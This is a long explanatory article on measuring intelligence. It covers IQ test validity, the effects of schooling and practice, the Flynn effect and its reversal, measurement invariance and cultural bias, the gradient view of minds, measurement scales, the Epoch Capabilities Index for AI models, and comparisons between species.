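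*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a lower figure, 0.22, in studies from this century. Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen an early version, suspected that these studies were unrepresentative. By 2000 the value of ability tests seemed settled, so researchers may have published mostly surprising results or studies meant to promote a new kind of test.

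Researchers still disagree about whether to use ability tests to select graduates and professionals. According to the University of Surrey (2024), Woods and Patterson propose dropping the tests altogether. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for keeping them.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

If test scores and job performance correlate at 0.3, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test can be expected to perform 0.3 standard deviations above average at the job. Someone with an IQ of 115 then has about a 62 percent chance of being a better worker than average, and someone with an IQ of 85 has about a 38 percent chance. If you pick two applicants at random and predict that the one with the higher score will be the better worker, you will be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with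 50 percent by chance.

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of performance among people with the same score is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95 percent, of the standard deviation among everyone. Knowing a person's score therefore reduces the uncertainty about their performance by only about 5 percent.

A large employer can still gain a lot from using the test. If it hires the 100 highest scorers from 1,000 applicants, their test scores will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for all 1,000, so their job performance will average about half a standard deviation above the mean. The employer benefits from this higher average even if the test misjudges some individuals, but those errors matter more to a rejected applicant who might well have been excellent.

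### Extra schooling

Children with higher IQs stay in school longer, so a simple correlation can't show whether school raises IQ. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that used three ways around this problem. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* gives the size of their analysis as 142 effects from 42 data sets, with over 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results by method:

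- **Cut-off dates.** Two children born a few days apart can start school a year apart, if their birthdays fall on either side of the cut-off. Researchers compare such children while allowing for the small difference in age. A year of school was worth 5.23 points.
- **Changes in the law.** When a government raises the school-leaving age, researchers can compare people just before and just after the change. An extra year was worth 2.06 points.
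- **Earlier scores.** Researchers compare people who had the same IQ as children but went on to spend different numbers of years in education. An extra year was worth 1.20 points.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different districts at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used the second method to study this reform. They compared the army test scores of over 100,000 young men, taken at about age 19, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points.

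The third method is the weakest, because a single childhood score depends partly on luck. If two girls both score 100 at age 11, the one who is actually brighter is more likely to go to university, and she would tend to score higher later anyway. The estimated benefit of higher education shrank when the 2024 paper with the formal model allowed for this luck.

It is less clear what school improves. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested whether education raises *g* or improves specific skills directly, using data from about 1,000 Scots who had taken a test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. If education raised *g*, people with more education should have done better on each test in proportion to how strongly it depends on *g*. The data fitted better if education had improved some specific skills directly. That would still be a real benefit, but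 three extra points from school may then not mean the same as a natural three-point difference between classmates.

### Practice, coaching and effort

People usually do better the second time they take a test. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of people who took ability tests more than once, with about 134,000 participants. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points, and it was larger when people got coaching or saw the same questions again. A later analysis by Jana Scharfen and colleagues found that scores improve little after the third attempt.

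Psychologists avoid repeating a test too soon because practice can raise scores. Someone who learns that matrix puzzles often involve adding or rotating shapes will solve more of them, but there is little reason to expect them to reason better about a mortgage. In 2007, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that gains from retesting were largest on the tests that depend least on *g*, which suggests that people mostly get better at the particular tasks.

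Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined experiments that offered rewards for good IQ scores, and found an average gain of nearly 10 points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), the gain was about 4 points for people who started above average and almost 15 for those who started below it. If so, many low scores would partly reflect boredom. Duckworth's team also had observers watch videos of boys taking an IQ test and rate the boys' effort. The researchers argued that motivation accounted for some of the test's success in predicting how the boys' lives turned out.

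The analysis included a 1978 experiment by Stephen Breuning. In 1987 the US National Institute of Mental Health found that Breuning had "knowingly, willfully, and repeatedly" engaged in misconduct and fabricated results in other work. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), the journal's retraction of the 1978 study led Duckworth and colleagues to retract their paper. Their retraction notice says that removing Breuning's study and adjusting for unpublished studies reduces the effect to 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant.

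Newer experiments also suggest that effort has only a minor effect on IQ scores. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reached this conclusion in 2022 after studying healthy adult volunteers. *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, a post on a testing company's forum, describes two later experiments by Bates, with 500 and 1,237 people. A randomly chosen half of each group received an incentive. Those people reported trying harder but didn't score higher.

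Bates also asked people about their effort both before and after the test, and only the answers they gave afterwards correlated with their scores. People who think they did well probably conclude that they tried hard, so the correlation doesn't show that trying hard helped. However, the participants were adult volunteers who were probably making a reasonable effort already. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence about unwilling test-takers, such as a teenager whose school sent him to a psychologist.

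### A century of rising scores

The largest known change in IQ scores, now called the Flynn effect, has occurred across whole populations. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented it in the 1980s. *To g or Not to g?* explains the two ways to detect it. Researchers can give the same people an old test and a new one and see whether they score lower against the newer norms, or they can give the same test to successive generations.

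Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade on full tests, 4.1 on tests of fluid ability, 3.0 on spatial tests and 2.1 on tests of crystallized ability. It is surprising that fluid scores rose most, because fluid tests are supposed to depend least on what people have learned.

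Non-verbal scores usually rise more than verbal scores, but not in every comparison. *To g or Not to g?* used tests of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Non-verbal scores had risen more when the researchers compared old and new versions of the test, but verbal scores had risen slightly more when they compared earlier and later generations of children.

The gains make test norms go out of date. At 3 points a decade, a person who gets 72 on a test with 20-year-old norms would get about 66 on a new one. An IQ of about 70 is the usual threshold for diagnosing intellectual disability, and in the United States the diagnosis can determine whether a murderer is eligible for the death penalty.

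Researchers have suggested many causes for the rise in IQ scores, including better nutrition, health care and schooling, smaller families, and less lead in the blood. Schooling probably accounts for some of the rise. If a year of school adds two or three points, five more years would add 10 to 15. But that doesn't explain why scores rose most on puzzles that schools don't teach.

### Falling scores

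The rise in IQ scores has now slowed or stopped in many countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* found that American adults gained only about 1.2 points a decade between the last two editions of the WAIS. Scores have fallen in other countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and another that found them in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas.

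Some researchers blamed genes, arguing that less intelligent people were having more children. Others blamed immigration. Both explanations say that the mix of families changed, so neither predicts a difference between brothers. If boys born in 1986 scored lower than boys born in 1976 only because they came from a different mix of families, brothers born in those two years should score about the same.

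Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, checked this with military test scores for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The rise, turning point and decline in scores all appeared among brothers. This is strong evidence against both explanations, at least in Norway, but it doesn't identify the cause, as they acknowledge in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*.

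The declines are also uneven. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a summary of a new analysis covering 1909 to 2025, reports yearly changes from −0.11 to +0.30 points, depending on the narrow ability. Older people still seem to be gaining. In *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026) studied about 129,000 people over 50 in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, the number of animals they could name in a minute rose by 0.48 standard deviations, equivalent to 7 IQ points. Mental arithmetic hardly improved. Much of the gain disappeared after adjustment for age and education.

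### Were our great-grandparents disabled?

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the total worldwide gain in IQ between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. Taken literally, this means that the average person in 1909 would have an IQ of about 70 by today's norms, and half the 1909 population would be at or below the threshold for intellectual disability. The psychologist Ulric Neisser similarly calculated that American children in 1932 would have averaged about 80 by the norms of the 1990s. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* quotes him as saying that "nearly one-quarter would have appeared to be 'deficient.'"

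This can't be right, because people in 1909 ran farms, businesses and governments. Nobody thinks half of them needed help to look after themselves. So the gains are either not gains in intelligence or gains in only some parts of it.

Flynn favoured the second answer. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the subtest that asks how two things are alike, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Flynn thought that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and reason about abstract rules, which earlier generations had less use for. If asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The tester wants to hear that both are mammals. The child didn't say so because it seemed too trivial, not out of stupidity.

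### Testing for measurement invariance

Flynn's dog and rabbit raise a general question, which is whether two people with the same ability but from different generations would get the same score. Measurement invariance requires that, on average, they would. Researchers can check this using the model of a test score from factor analysis, with one term added:

score = intercept + loading × ability + specific part

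The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is at the zero point of the scale. Researchers compare the generations in four steps, each stricter than the one before.

1. **Same pattern.** The same tests must go together in both generations. If arithmetic groups with reasoning in one and with vocabulary in the other, it may measure different things.
2. **Same loadings.** An increase in ability must raise each score by the same amount in both generations.
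3. **Same intercepts.** People with the same ability must have the same expected score on every test. If modern children do better at matrix puzzles than equally able children did in 1950, this step fails.
4. **Same leftover variation.** The specific parts must vary by the same amount.

The four tests have loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for matrix puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for coding. If *g* rises by half a standard deviation between two generations and nothing else changes, the scores should rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. If vocabulary instead rises by 0.1 and matrix puzzles by 1.0, *g* would have to rise by about 0.13 to explain the first change and about 1.4 to explain the second. No single rise in *g* can explain both, so at least one of the intercepts has changed.

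Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied such checks to five data sets. They compared Dutch adults in 1967 and 1999, Danish conscripts in 1988 and 1998, Estonian schoolchildren in the 1930s and 1990s, and two pairs of Dutch samples of children and teenagers. Invariance failed in all five, so the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Some of the gain may still have been real, but total scores can't show how much.

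The Norwegian army has used the same test of matrix puzzles, word similarities and mathematics since 1954, which makes its data especially useful for comparing scores over time. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise up to 1993 came mainly from the matrix puzzles, and the later fall mainly from word similarities and mathematics. Neither reflected a change in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, mentions more ordinary explanations for the fall: young men now use digital tools for calculations, and some of the words on the test are out of date.

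This fits well with the evidence from brothers. Something in the environment changed between 1976 and 1986, but it may have been how often boys did sums on paper or met old-fashioned words. Other declines are harder to dismiss as an artifact of the test. The German study found that fluid ability among students fell between 2012 and 2022 on a test that satisfied measurement invariance.

### Comparing cultures and social groups

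The same condition applies to comparisons between groups living at the same time. Suppose a test asks what a sonata is, and children from rich families are more likely to have heard the word. If a rich child and a poor child with the same ability have different expected scores, the test is biased, and comparing the two groups' averages will be misleading.

American tests have often passed this check. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023) criticize current testing in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, but they cite a study that found one of the Kaufman tests for children to be invariant across White, Black and Hispanic pupils. Wicherts and colleagues noted that comparisons between Black and White Americans had generally come much closer to invariance than their own comparisons between generations. The Flynn effect and the gap between groups therefore don't necessarily have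 the same causes.

Defenders of the tests also cite evidence about prediction. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* rejects the belief that the tests underestimate how well minority applicants will do. Black students in the United States have usually got slightly lower college grades than White students with the same test scores. Given Millsap's result, we should expect roughly this pattern from an unbiased test when the groups differ in average score, but other factors, such as worse treatment at college, could also produce it.

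Holden and Tanenbaum point to a 2018 survey in which school psychologists named three tests as the most appropriate for Black students. The test they used most, the WISC-V, wasn't one of them. Some of its questions depend on language that Black children may have encountered less often. An early version of the Kaufman test had 23 questions biased against Black children and 13 biased against White children. The researchers who discovered this said the biases roughly cancelled out, but Holden and Tanenbaum don't consider that good enough. They also describe how schools have used IQ tests to place too many Black and poor children in special education. After one such case, a court banned IQ tests for Black pupils in California. Holden and Tanenbaum want better tests rather than none, and they note that the gap between Black and White children's scores on the newer Kaufman test is about 5 points,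 about half the gap on other tests.

Both sides can be right, because invariance is a narrower condition than fairness. If bad schools or lead in the water lowered all of a child's abilities, the test could still be invariant and correctly measure the child's weaker reasoning. It wouldn't identify the cause or what the child could have done in better conditions. Invariance therefore doesn't support the claim that a gap between groups is genetic. It also doesn't settle whether a school should use the scores, which depends on whether the child gets useful help or just a worse education.

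Comparisons between distant cultures are much harder to defend. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Serpell asked English and Zambian children to copy patterns. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with wire, which they often used to make toys. The two groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only paper would have concluded that the English children were better at copying patterns.

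People can understand the same simple task differently. Researchers in Liberia asked Kpelle farmers to sort objects into groups, expecting them to put foods with foods and tools with tools. The farmers put the knife with the orange because you use a knife to cut an orange, and said that a wise man would do it this way. When a researcher finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the foods and tools into separate groups, as the test required.

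## Whether intelligence comes in degrees

The Kpelle farmers and the researchers disagreed about which way of sorting was clever, but they at least had the same kind of brain. It is harder to compare people with animals and machines, and some would say that a bee or a computer program has no intelligence to compare. Many biologists and philosophers reply that intelligence comes in degrees, with no sharp line between having it and lacking it. This is the gradient view, and the argument for it runs roughly like this:

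1. The abilities that make up intelligence, such as memory, learning and reasoning, vary by degree across organisms and machines.
2. Any cut-off between systems with intelligence and systems without it is only a convention.
3. So the useful question is how much intelligence a system has, and of what kind.

Darwin made the most famous statement of the view that intelligence comes in degrees in 1871, when he wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "is one of degree and not of kind". He thought that animals had at least the beginnings of memory, attention, curiosity and reason. He also pointed out that nobody can say at what age a baby becomes able to think abstractly.

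The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view a more practical form. You can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without reading its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works very well for people, fairly well for dogs and slightly for thermostats, so he saw no reason to expect a sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't. In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), Levin and Dennett extended this approach to living cells.

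Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has since developed the most ambitious version. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. You have to alter a clock's parts to change what it does, but you can turn a thermostat's dial without knowing how the heating works. You can train a dog with rewards, and you can sometimes change a person's life with a good argument. A system's place depends on which of these approaches gives the best prediction and control for the least effort. For example, researchers have used ordinary training to teach pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, whereas controlling the birds' neurons one by one would be far beyond current technology. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but assuming that it knows the difference would not help anyone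 make a better flask.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and list 26 characteristics that come with it, from persistence to morality. They think a thermostat has a little intelligence, because it keeps working towards a temperature from different starting points and you can change its goal, but a piece of granite has none.

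### Are the premises true?

The first premise is clearly true of some abilities. People and animals vary in how many items they can remember and how many attempts they need to learn something. Language is a harder case. An animal can have 10 signals or 20, but a grammar that lets you put one sentence inside another gives you an unlimited number of sentences, and nothing lies between a limited number and an unlimited one. In practice, though, people are limited too, because nobody can follow a sentence with 20 others nested inside it.

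Levin supports the second premise with intermediate cases. No parents without a mind suddenly had a child with one, and engineers can now combine living brain cells with robotics in almost any proportion. Anyone who holds that a robot with 5 percent living tissue doesn't really think and one with 95 percent does has to say where between them the line falls.

This shows that any exact line would be arbitrary, but there could still be a difference in kind. Dennett liked to discuss an argument by the philosopher David Sanford for the obviously false conclusion that there are no mammals. The argument is that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there were any mammals, there would have to be infinitely many, but there have been only finitely many. The ancestors of mammals changed so gradually that there was no first mammal, but a mouse is still a mammal and a trout isn't.

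A smooth change in the parts can also produce an abrupt change in what the whole can do. If engineers build a bridge one girder at a time, no car can cross until they add the last few. Similarly, if each robot in a series has slightly more brain tissue than the one before, it might not be slightly more intelligent. Levin says nobody has shown that mental abilities appear suddenly. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from studying the abilities, not from how finely engineers can vary the parts.

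The second premise is most convincing at the low end of the range. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, somewhat as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. You could say that the thermostat has a trace of intelligence and the marble has none, or that neither has any, and it is hard to see what discovery would prove you wrong. The dispute is more interesting for systems higher in the range.

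### Two proposed thresholds

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

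Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. An animal shown two identical objects (AA) has to choose another identical pair (BB) over a pair that differs (CD), and when shown two different objects (EF), it has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed without understanding "same" or "different", by choosing whichever display is about as varied as the one it was shown. In information theory, the variety in 16 different pictures is 4 bits, in two different pictures 1 bit, and in any number of identical pictures 0. An animal that judged by variety would therefore have trouble with "different" when there were only two pictures. Two baboons had this trouble, but two people who did the same task did not.

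The paper appeared with replies from other researchers, most of which Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, describes as vigorous opposition. Several replies cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason about relations better if researchers first gave them the experiences that prepare children to do so.

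Other critics accepted the large gap but explained it differently. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether it comes from external symbols, such as words, which people have and animals mostly don't. Gentner and Christie (2008) thought people are born with a talent for thinking about relations, and that this talent and language strengthen each other.

Feedback of this kind could turn a small difference into a large one. In the earlier example of mutualism, a strength of 0.2 raised two abilities from 100 to 125. A strength of 0.9 would raise them to 1,000, and with a strength of 1 or more they would grow without limit. So a gradual increase in how much two abilities help each other can produce what looks very much like a threshold, though this doesn't show that human minds evolved that way.

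Penn and colleagues are also less opposed to the gradient view than their title suggests. They say evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe human and animal minds as differing in how closely they approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules. If all the extinct species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees were still alive, there might be no obvious place to put the threshold, even if Penn and colleagues are right about every species living today.

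The physicist David Deutsch proposes a more radical threshold in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares this to the difference between a basic calculator, which can do only a few kinds of sum, and a computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. No extra feature would let a computer compute something that other computers can't. Deutsch points out that small changes can produce this sort of universality. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any number. If people have made a similar jump, a superintelligent machine could think faster than us and remember more, but we could in principle understand all its ideas.

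An explanation that would take you a million years to understand is beyond you in practice, even if you could understand it in principle. Universality in computing also can't be enough to make something an explainer, because a laptop has it. Deutsch agrees, and says that people have a special kind of program that nobody yet knows how to write. But until someone can describe this program, it is hard to check whether an ape or an AI model has it.

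Even if Deutsch is right that there is a definite threshold for general intelligence, people still differ in how quickly they come up with good explanations, and that is a large part of what we mean when we call someone intelligent.

### What does "more" mean?

Suppose a company releases an AI model every year, and the first three score 1, 4 and 9 on a test. Progress seems to be speeding up, since the gaps are 3 and 5. But someone might prefer to report the square roots of the scores, which rise steadily, or their logarithms, which rise by less each year.

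| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Gaps | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 and 5 | speeding up |
| Square root | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 1 | steady |
| Logarithm | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 and 0.35 | slowing down |

All three scales put the models in the same order. If you know only the order, you have an ordinal scale, and you can't say whether progress is speeding up. For that you need an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 40, and the two steps are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

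The Mohs scale of hardness is ordinal. It ranks a mineral above those it can scratch. The newsletter Notes from the Circus points out that corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The newsletter criticizes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for writing about "linearly increasing intelligence" as if intelligence already had a scale with equal steps. Altman also wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But if you undo the logarithm and call the result "intelligence", a tenfold increase in resources gives ten times as much. Both scales rank models in the same order, so any reason to prefer one has to come from outside the ranking.

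The psychologist Joel Michell made a more basic objection in 1997. He said that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts are related "both ordinally and additively". Length meets this condition, because a three-metre plank is as long as a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end. Whether intelligence does is a scientific question, and Michell complained that psychologists had built instruments to measure intelligence without first answering it.

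As Binet noted, you can't lay intelligence end to end, but there is an indirect way to check. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that an order can sometimes reveal whether there is a quantity behind it. Suppose success at a puzzle depends on the person's ability plus how easy the puzzle is. Anna does better on puzzle 2 than Ben does on puzzle 1, and Ben does better on puzzle 3 than Cara does on puzzle 2:

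Anna + ease of 2 > Ben + ease of 1

Ben + ease of 3 > Cara + ease of 2

If you add these together and cancel what appears on both sides, you get:

Anna + ease of 3 > Cara + ease of 1

So Anna has to do better on puzzle 3 than Cara does on puzzle 1. If she doesn't, and it isn't just bad luck, ability and ease don't add up in this way on any scale. Passing many such checks, with many people and puzzles, would be good evidence for equal units. The checks are difficult in practice because luck makes one person's result on one puzzle so unreliable.

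A university that wants to admit the 100 best applicants needs only their order, so Michell's objection matters little to it. The objection is serious for claims that compare the sizes of differences, such as that a programme helped weak pupils twice as much as strong ones, or that machines are getting smarter at an increasing rate.

### When nobody is simply ahead

There may not even be a single correct way to rank intelligence. Suppose A scores 9 on reasoning and 3 on memory, and B scores 5 and 6. If the two abilities are weighted equally, A ranks higher, with an average of 6 to B's 5.5. If memory counts twice as much as reasoning, B ranks higher, by about 5.7 to 5. A comes out ahead only if reasoning gets more than three sevenths of the weight. Even with equal weights, multiplying the scores instead of averaging them puts B ahead by 30 to 27.

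Some pairs are easier to rank. If C scores 8 on reasoning and 2 on memory, A is ahead of C on both, so A ranks higher whatever the weights are, as long as neither is negative. Such cases become rarer as you add more abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two random individuals is ahead on every ability would be 1 in 2 with two abilities, but only 1 in 512 with ten.

This is less of a problem for IQ tests, because the positive manifold means that sensible sets of weights produce similar rankings. There is much less reason to expect similar rankings when you compare a person with a crow or a chatbot.

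Supporters of the gradient view can accept all this. Levin denies that his continuum is a ladder with humans at the top, and says that the "degree" of a system's cognition is shorthand for the shape and size of many capacities. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to one kind of problem at a time. If an amoeba finds food in 100 steps and wandering at random would take 10,000, the amoeba is a hundred times as efficient as chance. This gives a number for each kind of problem, but to get a single number for the amoeba you would still have to choose how much weight to give each kind.

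### From the mouse to Einstein

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line, with a mouse near one end, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. The line continued far beyond Einstein. He thought most people imagine a wide gap between the village idiot and Einstein because they are used to comparing humans with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both concluded that AI might take a long time to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein very soon afterwards. The idea of a single line is much older. Darwin wrote of a "perfect gradation" from the mind of an "utter idiot" to that of Newton.

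The order in Yudkowsky's picture is fairly plausible, but the conclusion depends on the distances. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny if you measure by brain weight. A mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram, and Einstein's weighed 1,230 grams, slightly less than average for a man. But if you measure by contributions to physics, the mouse and the village idiot are both at zero and Einstein is far above them. Yudkowsky is right that people tend to exaggerate differences within their own species, but that doesn't tell you the true distances, and there may not be any.

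The prediction about speed makes sense without a scale of intelligence, because speed can be measured in years. In chess, computers took about 30 years to go from beating an ordinary club player in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997. They have progressed much faster in mathematics. Language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong in 2021, and five years later Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems on FrontierMath. So how long machines take to cross the human range depends on the subject and the methods.

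The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and cannot be ranked on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which hardly any human could do.

Kelly is right that many minds can't be put in a single order. But an AI could be better than every human at every mental task, and would then rank higher however those tasks were weighted. It could also matter without being better at everything. Humans decide what happens to squirrels' forests despite squirrels' excellent memory for nuts. For someone worried about what a machine could do to people, abilities such as planning, persuasion and invention should get most of the weight. An AI could be far ahead by that measure even if it were worse than humans or other animals at some tasks.

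### Putting AI models on one scale

Despite Kelly's objection, people want to know which AI model is better and by how much. No single benchmark can compare models over a long period, because old models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and new models score close to 100 percent on easy ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

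The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models near that level. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

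| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch starts with only the scores. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit the scores best. The results let you compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If you go by a single score for each, a model that gets 59 percent on WeirdML has a capability of about 150, and one that gets 25 percent on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 140. This works because other models were tested on both benchmarks, so the computer can calculate how hard one is relative to the other.

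The zero point and unit of the index are arbitrary. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that you could add the same number to every capability and difficulty without changing any prediction. You could also double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable.

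It is less clear whether the units are equal. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that, on ARC-AGI, ten more points always multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by about eight. But that constant ratio follows from the formula, which Epoch chose partly because it is simple. You could stretch the top half of the scale, change the formula to match, and get the same predictions with different gaps between the models.

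The choice of scale greatly affects how progress looks. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track "time horizons", a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so the two steps are roughly equal. The paper's formula converts these scores to time horizons of about 4 minutes, 30 minutes and 3 hours, which makes the second step nearly six times as large as the first. The best models were gaining a steady 0.55 points a year on the original scale, which means their time horizons were multiplying by more than seven each year. Both descriptions are accurate, but a graph of only one could easily leave readers too relaxed or too alarmed.

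Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't cleanly capture what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest approach, and it works quite well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81 percent of the variation. Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

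A model's place on the index depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If Epoch added ten more coding tests, the Claude models would probably rise. Epoch also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 in mathematics and only 155 overall, and the mathematics score is more useful to someone who needs help with a proof.

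## Comparing intelligence between species

When an animal fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not suit its senses, body or motivation. Two AI models can at least take the same test in the same form, but an elephant and a gibbon can't, because one has a trunk and the other has hands. Species are therefore hard to compare, whether human and animal minds differ only in degree, as Darwin thought, or are separated by a threshold.

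### Gibbons, elephants and a fish

Gibbons were once thought less intelligent than other apes, partly because they did badly on tests in which they had to pull a string to get the food tied to its other end. The strings lay on a flat surface, where gibbons struggle to pick them up because their long, hooked hands and short thumbs are suited to swinging through trees. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings to the gibbons' shoulder height, and they solved the problems easily.

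Elephants had similar trouble with the mirror test. A researcher marks a part of the body that the animal can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to find the mark on itself. Elephants failed in the 1980s, but their mirror was much smaller than they were and stood outside their enclosure. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.5 metres square that they could approach and look behind. One of them repeatedly touched a white cross on her head with her trunk. The other two didn't, but elephants cover themselves in mud and may not care about a small paint mark.

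Masanori Kohda and colleagues tested whether the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, recognises itself in a mirror. When they put a brown mark resembling a parasite on its throat, the fish looked in the mirror and then scraped its throat on the bottom of the tank. It hardly reacted to blue or green marks, so researchers who used only blue marks would have recorded a failure. Scientists still disagree about whether the fish recognises itself.

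Psychologists describe the problem using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who knows the subject but fails the exam because of anxiety and a student who knows nothing but passes by cheating.

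*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's more exact definition of capability, which holds that a system can do something if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tries. It also describes a 2020 paper in which the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that fair comparisons between people and machines have to allow for the machine's own limits on performance.

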